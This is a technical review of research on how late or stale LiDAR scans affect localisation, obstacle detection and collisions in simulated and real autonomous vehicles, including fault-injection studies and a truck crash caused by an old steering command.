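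The planner also affects how much a pose error matters. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024) compares planners for small racing cars, using first the true pose and then a particle filter's estimate. One planner completed laps at every tested level of tyre grip with the true pose, but only up to a friction coefficient of 0.6 with the estimate. A slower planner completed laps at every level even with the estimate. The survey attributes the difference to the first planner's higher speed, which makes it more sensitive to pose errors.

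### Higher speeds

Luo and Suh also repeated the corridor test with a 90 ms delay and maximum speeds of up to 5 m/s. Both the average and the greatest departure from the line generally increased with speed. The results appear only in a graph, which shows every departure under 1 m. The departure therefore grew by a much smaller factor than the speed, which increased tenfold.

There are several possible reasons for this. The corridor walls limit how far a robot can stray, and part of the departure occurred even without a delay. Luo and Suh report the robot's maximum speed setting but not the speed it reached, so it may also have driven more slowly. A real Jackal could not reach the highest setting, which was two and a half times its top speed.

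Luo and Suh suggest from this trend that a vehicle at 30 m/s, a motorway speed, could deviate by several metres in a lane about 4 m wide. They did not test this speed, which is six times their highest setting. Multiplying it by a 90 ms delay does give 2.7 m, but on a straight road that error is mostly along the lane, so comparing it with the lane's width is misleading. A car could still leave its lane at that speed because of a heading error, a late turn or a failed match, but these effects can't be predicted by scaling up results from a robot in a corridor.

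### From a Jackal to a car

The runs with the planner do not show why the robot missed its destination. The same late scans supplied both its pose and the positions of obstacles, so it may have been lost, avoiding walls that were not there, or both. Zhao and colleagues prevented this ambiguity in their own simulation by raising the walls 1 m off the ground, so that the robot had nothing to avoid.

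The fault Luo and Suh tested also combined late data with wrong timestamps. A run with the same delay but correct timestamps would have shown how much of the harm came from each. The results therefore provide little evidence about systems that receive late scans with correct timestamps.

Luo and Suh report too few runs to treat 60 ms as a threshold. They show one path for each delay and do not mention repeats, although AMCL relies on random sampling and can give different results from the same data. Zhao and colleagues ran each test five times for a similar reason. Luo and Suh also give no error for the planner without a delay, so it is unclear how much of the 0.095 m error at 30 ms came from the fault.

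The robot's total delay is also uncertain, because Luo and Suh report only the delay they added. *A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control* (Festl and Stolz, 2025) puts the delays in vehicle control systems at up to a few hundred milliseconds, from sources such as sensor processing and mechanical response. If the robot's software was already slow, an extra 60 ms may have pushed the total delay over a limit that a faster system would not have reached.

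AMCL is still in use. ROS's *nav2 amcl* describes the version for ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, as largely a port "without any algorithmic changes". The results are therefore relevant to indoor robots, but less directly to cars, because AMCL uses a flat map and, by default, only 30 beams from each scan, while Autoware matches a three-dimensional point cloud and combines the result with IMU and speed data.

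Luo and Suh call their results preliminary and planned to repeat the work on Apollo. They report no collisions; at worst, the robot failed to reach its destination. Testing whether a timing fault can make a full-size car hit something requires a driving stack with realistic vehicle dynamics, and other researchers have since done this in simulation.

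## A simulated car that hits a curb

Shahriar and colleagues used Autoware to drive a simulated car through a model of Nishishinjuku, a district of Tokyo, while the software treated old but genuine LiDAR scans as current. The car collided head-on with a truck, braked for a vehicle that had already passed, and hit a curb after its position estimate drifted. Shahriar presented the work, called DejaVu, in March 2026 at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Only the curb collision involves localisation, and it is the outcome with the least evidence.

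### The simulated car

The test ran in AWSIM Labs, a simulator built on the Unity game engine. The simulator sends sensor data to Autoware and moves the car according to the driving commands Autoware returns, so the test was closed-loop. A single simulated clock times all the sensors, so an ordinary clock offset is unlikely to have caused the failures.

The car had three LiDARs, an IMU, a satellite receiver and a camera for traffic lights. Autoware received old scans from all three LiDARs. It detected other road users in the scans with a neural network from the same family as CenterPoint and PointPillars. A tracker linked the detections over time to estimate how each object was moving. Autoware also used the LiDAR points to build an occupancy grid, a map of the free and blocked space around the car. Since the only camera was for traffic lights, the car had no other sensor that could detect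 an obstacle missing from an old scan.

### A missed truck and a vehicle that had passed

The collision with the truck happened at an intersection. Shahriar and colleagues report that the software failed to detect the oncoming truck, even though nearby objects were within range of the sensors.

An old scan normally still shows an approaching vehicle, but too far away, so a complete miss needs another explanation. The scan may have been taken before the truck came into view, or the tracker may have failed to follow the truck. Shahriar and colleagues point out that the tracker can treat the old and current copies of one object as two objects, which would distort its estimate of the object's speed. They do not report whether this happened with the truck.

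The unnecessary braking was the opposite error, because the old data still showed a vehicle that was no longer there. A scan less than a second old can cause this error. A vehicle 4.5 m long that crosses in front of a car 1.9 m wide has to travel 6.4 m to clear the car's path, which takes 0.8 seconds at 8 m/s. Shahriar and colleagues warn that such braking could lead to a rear-end collision, but they do not report one.

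Both errors can occur even with a perfect pose estimate, so they are evidence about perception rather than localisation.

### SLAM or map matching

Shahriar and colleagues attribute the curb collision to drift in "SLAM modules" but do not name the localisation program. This omission matters because old scans can corrupt the map that a SLAM system builds, but not a stored one.

The evidence points strongly to map matching. Autoware's launch files start the NDT scan matcher by default, and its listed alternatives are YabLoc, Eagleye, AR tags and LiDAR markers, none of which is a SLAM system. Autoware's documentation covers SLAM programs in its guide to creating maps, which is done before launching the driving software.

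The simulator's standard demonstration supports the same conclusion. Autoware Foundation's *Quick Start Demo* uses the same district, sensor set and ROS version as the experiment. In the demo, the user downloads two finished map files, a point cloud and a lane map, before starting Autoware. According to Autonoma Labs' *AWSIM Environment*, Autoware uses the point cloud file for localisation.

The simulated car therefore almost certainly matched its scans to a stored map, and "SLAM" is probably a loose term for localisation. The researchers could have replaced the default program without mentioning it, but nothing in their description suggests that they did. "Drift" may also be a loose term, because with a stored map the pose error need not have accumulated from scan to scan and could have appeared within a few scans.

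### From an old scan to the curb

The table separates what Shahriar and colleagues report from what follows from Autoware's usual design.

| Stage | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR data | The software treated old scans as current | Reported |
| Scan matching | Old scans matched the map at places the car had already left | Inferred |
| Pose estimate | The estimated pose moved away from the true one | Reported, but not measured |
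| Planning | The pose error reached the planner | Reported, without details |
| Control | The car steered to correct its position relative to the wrong pose | Inferred |
| Obstacle detection | The software did not detect the curb in time, or did not react to it | Inferred |
| Car | The car hit the curb | Reported, with a figure |

The default matcher looks for the pose where a scan best fits the map, and a stale scan fits best at the pose where the car captured it. At 8 m/s, a scan that is half a second old would match 4 m behind the car. Autoware's filter combines the matched pose with the car's speed and rotation, which still indicate normal forward movement, so the final estimate probably falls somewhere between the old position and the true one.

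The satellite receiver might not have corrected the error. In Autoware's default design, the satellite position helps to find the car's initial pose, and the scan matcher can also use it as an extra constraint. The filter's only regular inputs are the matcher's pose and the motion estimate from the speed and IMU data.

On a straight road, a pose that lags behind the car is wrong along the lane, so the lag alone does not explain a curb collision. The car may have turned right too late, which in Japan, where traffic drives on the left, would take it towards the far curb. Or the error may have grown too large for the matcher to recover, and the estimated pose could then have been wrong in any direction. Shahriar and colleagues do not report whether the car was turning.

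The paper reports that the drift reached the planner, which could mean two things. The planner may have produced a sound path on the map, which the car then followed from the wrong position. Or the wrong pose may have led the planner to choose a bad path, for example by placing the car in a different lane. A record of the planned path would show which happened, but the paper does not include one.

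The steering controller relies on the estimated pose, so the pose error probably made it steer the car off its path. It uses model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the steering that should keep the car closest to its path over a short period ahead. The separate speed controller compensates for delay, but it can't correct for the age of a scan that appears current.

There are several possible reasons why obstacle detection, which should have been the last protection, failed. Autoware's ground filter can remove a low curb, and an old scan shows the curb at its earlier position relative to the car. Autoware also identifies obstacles by comparing LiDAR points with the point cloud map. If the estimated pose is where the car captured the old scan, the scan matches the map and the comparison shows nothing unusual.

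Localisation and obstacle detection both received the same outdated scans, so the run can't show how much each contributed to the collision. Shahriar and colleagues attribute it to localisation drift, which is plausible, but the car may also have missed a chance to stop because its obstacle data was outdated.

### One figure and a few sentences

The evidence for the curb collision is two figures with the same caption, one of them in the appendix, and a few brief remarks. Shahriar and colleagues do not give the drift in metres, the number of runs or the share of runs that ended in a collision. Their remarks on the curb case also omit the car's speed and the age of the scans.

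The missing drift figure is the most serious gap. A simulator records exactly where the car is, so the researchers could have compared the true and estimated positions throughout the run. This would have shown whether the estimated pose was wrong before the car left its lane, how quickly the error grew and whether it was mainly lengthwise or sideways. Without that comparison, the claim that localisation caused the collision depends on the researchers' own interpretation of the run.

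Neither the caption nor the remarks describe a run of the same route with fresh scans. The car would probably have completed it, since Autoware's developers distribute this simulated district as a working demonstration, but that run would show how close to the curb the car normally drives there. If it usually passes within 30 cm, a small pose error could cause a collision, whereas the error would have to be much larger if the car were in the middle of a wide lane.

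One collision shows that the fault can cause a collision, but gives almost no information about how often it does. Even if the researchers made only one run, a fault that causes a collision in 5% of drives would have a 5% chance of producing this result. Ten collisions in ten independent runs would be far more informative, because that would happen less than 5% of the time if the collision rate were below about 74%. If the researchers made several runs and illustrated the most striking one, the collision doesn't support even a weak conclusion about the rate.

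The number of runs matters even more because the simulated traffic is random. TIER IV, which developed the original AWSIM, lets users set the number of vehicles and the seed for the random traffic, so researchers can vary the traffic while keeping the route the same. The curb collision may be easier to reproduce than a collision with a truck, because the curb is always in the same place.

The simulated district also differs from a real one in ways that affect scan matching. According to Autonoma Labs, buildings have the greatest influence on Autoware's position estimate. In the original AWSIM demonstration, TIER IV reproduced the real roads and lanes but simplified the buildings to make the simulation run faster. Simple buildings could make matching easier, because there are fewer details that differ from the map. They could also make it harder, because a plain wall has few features for fixing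 the car's position along the street. If AWSIM Labs uses the same simplified buildings, the drift in the experiment could have been larger or smaller than on the real streets.

Repeating the experiment exactly may become difficult. Autoware's *AWSIM simulator* lists AWSIM Labs as archived, though the original AWSIM is still maintained.

The sidewalk case that Tanaka and colleagues simulated with Autoware gives some independent support to the later steps of the chain, making it more credible that a wrong pose caused the curb collision in Nishishinjuku. But they displaced LiDAR points instead of using old scans, so their result does not show how large a pose error the old scans produced.

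### Detection scores on recorded data

Most of the numbers in the study come from separate open-loop tests on recorded data. Shahriar and colleagues tested two detection models that combine camera images with LiDAR scans. They ran MVXNet on KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany, and BEVFusion on nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore. In each test, they delayed the LiDAR, the camera or both by up to five frames.

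The scores below are mean average precision, out of 100. A model scores higher for finding objects in the right places and lower for false detections.

| Model | Object | No delay | LiDAR one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | Cars | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet | Pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet | Cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion | Cars | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion | Pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 |
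| BEVFusion | Motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 |

Delaying the camera had much less effect. MVXNet's scores barely changed, and a one-frame delay reduced BEVFusion's score for cars by 7.4%. Longer LiDAR delays reduced MVXNet's scores further, while BEVFusion's stayed roughly level after the first frame of delay.

A model that scores 9.7 may still have found more than one car in ten, because the KITTI benchmark normally accepts a detected car only if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least 70%, measured as their shared volume divided by their combined volume. Suppose a car 4 m long moves 1 m relative to the sensor in the 100 ms between frames. If the model places the car exactly where the old scan shows it, the boxes share 3 m of a combined length of 5 m, an overlap of 60%, so the detection counts as a failure even though the model found the car.

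In the study's example images, when the LiDAR was five frames late, the model placed some boxes closer to the objects' earlier positions and missed other objects altogether. Mean average precision combines both errors in one number, although a planner can still slow down for a car detected 1 m out of place but not for one the model missed.

The length of a frame also differs between the two datasets, so the two models' scores can't show which tolerates a given delay better. KITTI's LiDAR records about ten scans a second, so one frame is about 100 ms. In nuScenes, the LiDAR records 20 scans a second, but people labelled the objects only twice a second. The description of the test gives the delay only in frames, so one frame could mean 50 ms or half a second, depending on which frames the researchers counted. If it was half a second, that might explain why longer delays did little further harm,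 because most moving cars would already have been too far out of place to count.

The largest drop, 88.5%, applies only to car detection with MVXNet. The equivalent drop for BEVFusion was 65.6%. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Barat and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier result as a drop of more than 88% "across multiple detection models", but the original figures do not support that wording.

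Shahriar and colleagues also used the KITTI recordings to test MMF-JDT, a model that detects objects and tracks them from frame to frame. By contrast, this model depended more on the camera than on the LiDAR, and a camera delay of three frames reduced its tracking accuracy for cars by 73%. Tracking accuracy here accounts for missed objects, false detections and cases where the model confuses one object with another. Only one tracking model was tested, so the result may reflect how MMF-JDT combines its sensors rather than how tracking works in general.

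### Why the scores do not measure localisation

None of these tests estimated the pose of the car that made the recording. A detector gives the positions of objects relative to the car, and the score compares them with the true relative positions. If a parked car is 20 m ahead, a detector that places it there is correct even if the localisation software has put the driving car on the wrong street. If an old scan puts the parked car 21 m ahead, the detection score can fall even though the driving car's pose is exact.

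The tests also did not match any scans to a map, so a drop from 84.1 to 9.7 can't be converted into metres of drift. Localisation mostly relies on scans of buildings and other fixed structures, which it can combine with measurements of the car's speed and rotation. A single late scan could ruin a frame's detection score and still have little effect on the pose.

The scores do not explain the simulated collisions either, because the simulated car did not use MVXNet, BEVFusion or MMF-JDT. Its detector used LiDAR, and its only camera was for traffic lights, so the finding that tracking depends on the camera does not apply to it. The recorded tests give a plausible reason why late LiDAR data can disrupt obstacle detection, but the truck collision is a separate result, and some of its details are also missing.

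### The researchers' stated limits

Shahriar and colleagues did not test a physical vehicle. They note that sensor noise, delays in the steering and brakes, and problems in connecting the parts could change the result. These factors could weaken or strengthen the effect. Noisy scans might make an old scan harder to use, but a real car's delayed response to steering commands leaves less time to correct an error.

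The hardware test used a laboratory bench, where small computers connected by an automotive network replayed KITTI recordings and software paired the images with the scans. The software was meant to accept only pairs captured within 100 ms of each other, but under the fault it accepted pairs captured further apart. This supports the first step in the chain, in which software accepts old data as current. The bench did not include localisation software or a vehicle.

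Anyone causing the fault deliberately would need access to the vehicle's internal network and detailed knowledge of its sensors. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that gaining this knowledge would add complexity and could make the interference easier to detect. They add that irregular delays on a real network could make the effect weaker and less predictable.

The need for access makes a deliberate fault less likely, but does not change the effect of an old scan once the software accepts it. Old scans can also get new timestamps by accident, when a program stamps data on arrival. But the simulated fault was severe because old data repeatedly replaced fresh data from all three LiDARs. An accidental fault that affects one sensor or a few scans would leave the software with more correct data, so its consequences could well be milder.

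Finally, the researchers caution that the recorded datasets have lower frame rates than many real-time systems. At 30 frames a second, a one-frame delay lasts only 33 ms, a third as long as in the KITTI recordings. An object moving at 10 m/s relative to the car would be 0.33 m out of place instead of 1 m. For the 4 m car in the earlier example, the boxes would overlap by about 85%, and the detection would count as correct.

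## Fault-injection studies and how they measure the chain to collision

In fault-injection studies, researchers add a known fault to a simulated car's data, let the car drive, and record what happens at each stage from the sensor to the car's motion on the road. Such studies can supply what the account of the curb collision in simulated Tokyo lacked: a measured pose error, a number of runs and a comparison with fault-free data. A 2025 study tested Autoware this way by removing data or adding noise, but it did not delay any scans. Two 2026 studies include late scans, but neither reports their effect on localisation.

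### The same drive with and without a fault

Researchers run the same scenario with healthy data and again with the fault, keeping the route, weather and traffic the same, so any difference comes from the fault or from chance. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (Matos, Durães and Cunha, 2025) defines each fault by the sensor it affects, its type, where on the route it begins and how long it lasts. Starting the fault at a set place is better than starting it at a set time, because a car that drives slightly slower in one run would otherwise meet the fault at a different point on the road.

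They also checked that each fault took effect by recording the messages just before and after the injection point. With the injection switched off, the two records were identical. When they silenced a sensor, the message rate after the injection point fell to zero. For a delay, the equivalent check would compare the time each scan was captured with the time it reached the localisation program.

To trace a timing fault through to a collision, researchers need a measurement at every stage. They calculate the pose error by comparing the car's estimated pose with the true pose from the simulator. Planned clearance is the smallest gap the software expects between the car and a curb or obstacle along the planned path, while true clearance is the gap the car actually leaves. The log should also record when the car leaves its lane, whether it collides and whether it completes the route. If every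 entry uses the simulator's clock, the order of events is clear.

Clearance alone ignores speed, since a gap of 15 m is ample at 5 m/s and too short at 20 m/s. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine the two:

safety margin = distance to the nearest object in the car's path − stopping distance

At 10 m/s with braking of 4 m/s², a car needs 12.5 m to stop, so a parked car 20 m ahead leaves a margin of 7.5 m. At 13 m/s the stopping distance is 21.1 m and the margin is −1.1 m. Jha and colleagues consider the car safe while the margin is positive both lengthwise and sideways. They count lane boundaries as objects, so leaving the lane is a hazard even if the car hits nothing.

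These studies take the distance to an obstacle from the car's own sensors, so a late scan would overstate both the distance and the margin as the car approaches. Using the true distance from the simulator avoids this error.

### An invented example with 40 runs

The figures in this example are invented. A simulated car drives a short urban route with one turn past a curb. Researchers run the route with 20 different traffic patterns, each once with healthy data and once with late scans. They count a pose error as large if it exceeds 0.44 m, the limit Reid and colleagues give for a mid-size car on a local street.

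| Invented data | Healthy | Late scans |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with a large pose error | 0 | 12 |
| Runs in which the car left its lane | 0 | 8 |
| Smallest planned clearance to the curb (median) | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Smallest true clearance to the curb (median) | 0.6 m | 0.2 m |
| Collisions | 0 | 4 |
| Completed routes | 20 | 14 |

In the two remaining runs with late scans, the car stopped and ran out of time.

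The planned clearance is the same in both columns, so the planner typically produced sound paths and the car followed them from the wrong position. If the planned clearance had shrunk too, the planner would have been choosing bad paths. A log like this would have shown which of these happened in the curb collision in Tokyo.

Suppose the log shows that in three of the four collisions, the pose error became large before the car left its lane and hit the curb. In the fourth, the car hit a van while its pose error was only 0.1 m. Localisation error did not cause that collision, but a simple count of collisions would include it.

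The observed collision rate is 4 in 20, or 20%, but another 20 runs could easily give a different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed collision rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Four collisions in 20 faulty runs give p = 0.2 and an interval of 8% to 42%. No collisions in 20 healthy runs give an interval of 0% to 16%, which overlaps the first. If the fault had no effect and the four collisions were distributed at random among the 40 runs, all four would occur in faulty runs about 5% of the time. With 20 collisions in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to 13% to 29%.

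The pose errors from the same runs give much stronger evidence. If large errors occurred in 12 of the 40 runs at random, all 12 would be among the 20 runs with the fault only about once in 44,000 tries. A study that records only collisions therefore misses its best evidence that the fault affects localisation.

### Random and targeted faults

The choice of faults also affects the result. Jha and colleagues built a tool called DriveFI and tested it on two driving stacks, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They ran 5,000 experiments with random faults over several weeks and found no hazard. Of the faults that flipped a single bit, 1.93% disturbed the steering, throttle or brake commands, and the software recovered every time.

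According to Jha and colleagues, the software recalculates its state 60 to 100 times a second, so a brief error has little time to spread. Kalman filtering and command smoothing further reduce its effect, and many driving situations leave enough room for a mistake.

They then used a statistical model of the stack to predict which faults would turn a positive safety margin negative. The candidates were 98,400 faults that set a program's output to its minimum or maximum value. Simulating all of them would have taken 615 days. The model selected 561 in under four hours, and 460 of these caused hazards in simulation. The hazards occurred in only 68 of 7,200 scenes (single camera frames).

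Because the researchers selected faults that the model predicted would be dangerous, the 82% hazard rate among them measures how well the model predicts danger, not how often faults in general cause harm. The random experiments come closer to a general rate, but only for brief faults. Persistent delays in LiDAR scans differ from brief faults because each recalculation starts from old data.

### Lost and noisy data in CARLA

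Matos and colleagues connected Autoware to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A simulated van followed one urban route using LiDAR, satellite positioning and an IMU. The camera did not work with their version of Autoware, so they left it out and the van ignored traffic lights. Faults began at one of five places: a straight road at the start, a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing or a junction without signals. Each fault lasted until the end of the run.

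The researchers tested two types of fault. In a silent failure, the sensor stopped sending data. Severe noise added random errors, which moved LiDAR points by 2 to 10% of their distance from the sensor, so a point 30 m away could move by up to 3 m. The noise changed IMU readings by 5 to 50%. For satellite positions, it had a standard deviation of 0.0002 degrees, which the researchers equate with about 10 m, though 0.0002 degrees of latitude is about 22 m.

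The study had 100 runs. In the first 25, with only normal sensor noise, the van always completed its route. The next 50 covered every combination of five kinds of sensor data, two types of fault and five starting places, with one run each:

| Sensor data | Silent failure (5 runs) | Severe noise (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 5 collisions | 5 timeouts |
| IMU: gyroscope | 5 completed | 3 collisions, 1 departure, 1 timeout |
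| IMU: accelerometer | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| IMU: orientation | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Satellite position | 5 completed | 5 completed |

A departure means the van left its lane or route without hitting anything. A timeout means it did not finish within three minutes, usually because it had stopped.

When the LiDAR stopped sending data, the van kept driving until it hit another vehicle or a pedestrian, but severe LiDAR noise made it stop without a collision. Noisy readings from the gyroscope, which measures how fast the van turns, were worse than missing ones. Matos and colleagues explain that the Kalman filter ignores missing readings and the scan matcher corrects the heading estimate frequently, whereas noisy readings add error to the estimate between corrections.

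The last 25 runs repeated the severe gyroscope noise, five times for each place where the noise began. Of the 30 runs, including the original five, 17 ended in collisions (57%, with a 95% interval of 39% to 73%), 6 in departures and 7 in timeouts. None completed the route. The repeats show that a single run can be misleading. When the noise began at the right turn, the first run ended in a timeout, the mildest kind of failure, but three of the five repeats ended in collisions and two in departures.

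Matos and colleagues did not repeat the other combinations, so the evidence that the van tolerates them is weaker than it looks in the table. The van completed all ten runs with satellite faults, but the Wilson interval for its failure rate still extends to 28%. The researchers also point out that satellite positions would matter more on open highways, where the scan matcher has fewer features to use. They describe their tool as silencing the whole IMU at once, so the three silent IMU rows may all show the same fault.

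The results do not include measurements of pose error, so the collisions after LiDAR silence could come from a lost position, undetected obstacles or both. The van hit vehicles and pedestrians, which suggests that undetected obstacles played a large part.

None of these faults closely resembles a late scan. A silent LiDAR leaves a gap in the data that the software could detect, and severe noise blurs the walls that the matcher needs. A late scan arrives intact and fits the map well, but at the vehicle's earlier pose. It might therefore fail to trigger whatever made the van stop when the LiDAR was noisy, but the study did not test this.

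In the paper's published peer review, one reviewer asked for a comparison with real data and questioned why the study omitted other faults, such as offsets and readings stuck at one value. Matos and colleagues replied that they had chosen silence and severe noise as representative extremes to demonstrate their method. They left delay, jitter and the comparison with real data to later work. The finding that LiDAR and gyroscope faults do the most harm therefore applies to one configuration of Autoware on one route.

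### A toolkit that delivers earlier scans

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit that adds faults to recorded camera, LiDAR and radar data. Of its 94 fault routines, 27 are for LiDAR, and two of those affect timing. One replaces each scan with the scan from one, two, four or eight frames earlier. At ten scans a second, this makes the data 0.1 to 0.8 seconds late, and in that time a car moving at 10 m/s travels 1 to 8 m. The other routine repeats the last healthy scan for as long as the fault lasts.

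A fixed delay and a repeated scan should affect localisation differently, because the age of the data stays constant under a fixed delay but grows by 0.1 seconds per frame when a scan is repeated. After ten frames, the repeated scan is a second old.

The toolkit applies at most one fault to each frame and records which original scan it delivered. A researcher could therefore run a localisation program on the altered recording and plot pose error against the exact age of the data, without noise or missing points affecting the result. The random seeds are also recorded, so researchers can test two programs on identical faults.

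Such a test needs to examine the start and end of a delay separately from the steady period between them. Suppose the car moves 1 m per scan and the toolkit begins a four-frame delay after scan 100. The next scan delivered is number 97, so the car appears to jump back 3 m. It then appears to move forward normally until the delay ends, when it appears to jump forward 5 m. An odometry program may fail at these jumps even if it handles the steady delay. On a real car, a delay that builds up gradually in a queue would not cause the backward jump.

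The old scan's timestamp matters just as much, because it determines whether the scan is stale or merely late. A test that doesn't specify the timestamp can't show which of these faults a program tolerates.

Possenti and colleagues illustrate the faults on Boreas, a public driving dataset, but report no localisation or driving results. They have not calibrated the severity levels against real degraded sensors, and they advise treating results from the toolkit as evidence of sensitivity rather than as safety figures. Tests on these altered recordings are open-loop.

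### A simulated race with scans 200 ms late

In *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026) tested late LiDAR scans in a closed-loop simulation where a small racing car had to overtake a slower one. A neural network decided how to blend the commands of two controllers: one that followed a planned racing line and one that steered towards open space in the LiDAR scan. For comparison, a second system predicted where several steering angles would take the car over a short time and rejected those that seemed to lead to a collision.

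In the impaired runs, every scan arrived 200 ms late. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm and dropped 30% of scans at random. The software received the previous scan again in place of each dropped one. In about 9% of updates, at least two scans in a row were missing, which made the data even older. The researchers also added false points 10 cm from the sensor to 0%, 20% or 40% of the scans.

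The study recorded completed overtakes, collisions, departures from the track and timeouts. It classed a run as unsafe if the gap in front of the car stayed below 0.35 m for three control steps, or a tenth of a second. The program that calculated these results read the original scans, so the delay did not distort the measured gap.

With healthy data, the blended controller overtook successfully in all ten runs and the comparison system in nine. Ten runs are too few to show a difference, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (72% to 100% and 60% to 98%). Each impaired setting had 30 runs, but the results appear only in a graph. As the number of false points increased, the blended controller's rate of safe overtakes fell more slowly than the comparison system's. The comparison system failed mainly through timeouts and unsafe gaps. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel suggest that false points made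 the track ahead look blocked, and that late and repeated scans kept the system cautious for longer.

This experiment can't show how much harm the delay did, because every impaired run had the same delay, noise and rate of dropped scans, and only the false points varied. The car also took its own position directly from the simulator, so a late scan could misplace the other car or the track walls but could not corrupt the pose.

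Using the true position has the advantage of ruling out drift as a cause of failure, so the experiment isolates the car's response to obstacles. In Luo and Suh's test with the planner running, late scans affected both the pose and the obstacles. The obstacle error may be small while overtaking. If the car is catching up with the other at 1 m/s, a 200 ms delay changes the measured gap by only 20 cm.

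### Error-propagation graphs

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences and traces how an error spreads from a sensor to the movement of a car, robot or drone. It presents each attack as a graph in which every node is an attack, a software error or a physical result such as a collision. An arrow from one node to another can carry a condition that must hold for the first to cause the second.

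The nodes also have ratings, such as continuity and intensity. Continuity is low if an error affects a single frame and high if it occurs reliably in every frame. Intensity is low if the error is too small to distinguish from an ordinary fault. Two experts drew each graph independently and then agreed on one version.

For LiDAR localisation, false laser returns lead to a wrong estimate of the vehicle's motion and then to a wrong pose. The wrong pose leads to a planning error, and the vehicle leaves the road. The version of this path for SLAM ends in drift, and it also requires the LiDAR to dominate the other sensors when the software combines them.

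None of the LiDAR localisation paths ends in a collision. The graph for attacks on camera-based SLAM does, but only if the vehicle has no obstacle avoidance. The same condition makes sense for a wrong LiDAR pose, since the car that Tanaka and colleagues simulated drove onto the sidewalk but still stopped before hitting a guardrail.

A late scan could enter this path at the motion estimate, since the laser returns themselves are genuine. A steady delay would have high continuity because it affects every scan. Zhang and colleagues consider continuity critical because Kalman filters and tracking software can correct a brief error, while a sustained one leads to repeated wrong decisions. This reasoning fits the results of Jha and colleagues, whose random faults had almost no lasting effect.

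Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, researchers had evaluated only four with sensor fusion. An attack that misleads a program that uses only LiDAR may fail against a stack like Autoware, which also uses speed and IMU data.

The graphs contain no distances or probabilities. An arrow shows only that one error can cause another, so a complete path from sensor to road does not give a collision rate. In stationary tests by Tanaka and colleagues, displaced LiDAR points produced maximum pose errors of 7 to 24 m, depending on the scene and sensors. These figures show how large a scan matcher's error can be when points are displaced, but they are not estimates for late scans. At 10 m/s, a scan would have to be 0.7 seconds old for delay alone to put the pose 7 m behind the car.

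### Repeatable tests and real timing faults

Methods that make simulations repeatable can also remove the faults under study. Matos and colleagues ran CARLA in synchronous mode, in which simulated time advances only when another program requests the next step. A slow computer makes the run take longer but doesn't change when events occur in simulated time. If the simulator also waits for the driving software, an overloaded computer has no effect on the driving. A scan match that takes 300 ms of real time may take no simulated time, but a real car at 10 m/s would travel 3 m in those 300 ms.

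CARLA's default asynchronous mode does not wait for the driving software, so output from slow software arrives late. This makes the mode more realistic for studying overload. However, the results depend on the test computer's speed and can vary between runs, so researchers need more runs and have to report the hardware. Neither mode includes clock offsets between sensors unless researchers add them.

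Replaying recorded data has a similar drawback if the messages always arrive in the same order. On a busy computer, an IMU reading may arrive just before the software processes a scan in one run and just after it in the next. Li and colleagues found that this kind of desynchronisation can ruin a pose estimate, but a replay in which the IMU reading always arrives first can't reproduce it. Likewise, 20 identical runs with the same random seed show that a failure is reproducible, but provide no more information than one run about how often it happens.

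Combined faults are realistic, because an overloaded computer can both delay scans and drop them. Researchers have to run the faults in different combinations to separate their effects. Testing every on/off combination of Elgouhary and El-Wakeel's three faults (delay, noise and dropped scans) would take 240 runs, with 30 for each of the eight combinations. The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues can isolate a delay, but it applies only one fault to each frame, so it can't deliver a scan that is both late and noisy unless someone adds a routine for that.

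The size of a pose error alone doesn't determine what the car will do, because the same absolute trajectory error can come from a harmless lag on a straight road or a sideways shift beside a curb. Driving outcomes reported without pose errors are just as hard to interpret. In the 17 collisions with severe gyroscope noise, Matos and colleagues attribute the erratic steering to a wrong heading between scan matches. Comparing the estimated heading with the true heading in the simulator just before each collision would test that explanation.

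## Road crashes involving stale data or a doubted position

Simulations can show that a timing fault can cause a collision, but not that one has done so on a road. Three well-documented crashes of real vehicles each resemble part of the sequence from timing fault to collision. A truck's software executed an old steering command, a car's driving system shut down because of a false alarm about its position, and a desert racing vehicle hit a concrete barrier while its position estimate was wrong. The published accounts of these crashes do not mention a LiDAR timing fault.

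### An old command on Interstate 10

On 6 April 2022, a truck fitted with TuSimple's driving system was travelling through Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and an engineer aboard. According to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*, the truck turned sharply left across a lane when they tried to engage the system, and hit a concrete barrier. The safety driver took over the steering. No one was injured, and the damage was limited to a scuffed tyre and a radar unit.

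According to an internal company report cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), the accident happened because someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it, and the system executed a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. The software should have erased the command but had not. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a truck covers about 4.4 km in that time, so the command may have been meant for a different stretch of road.

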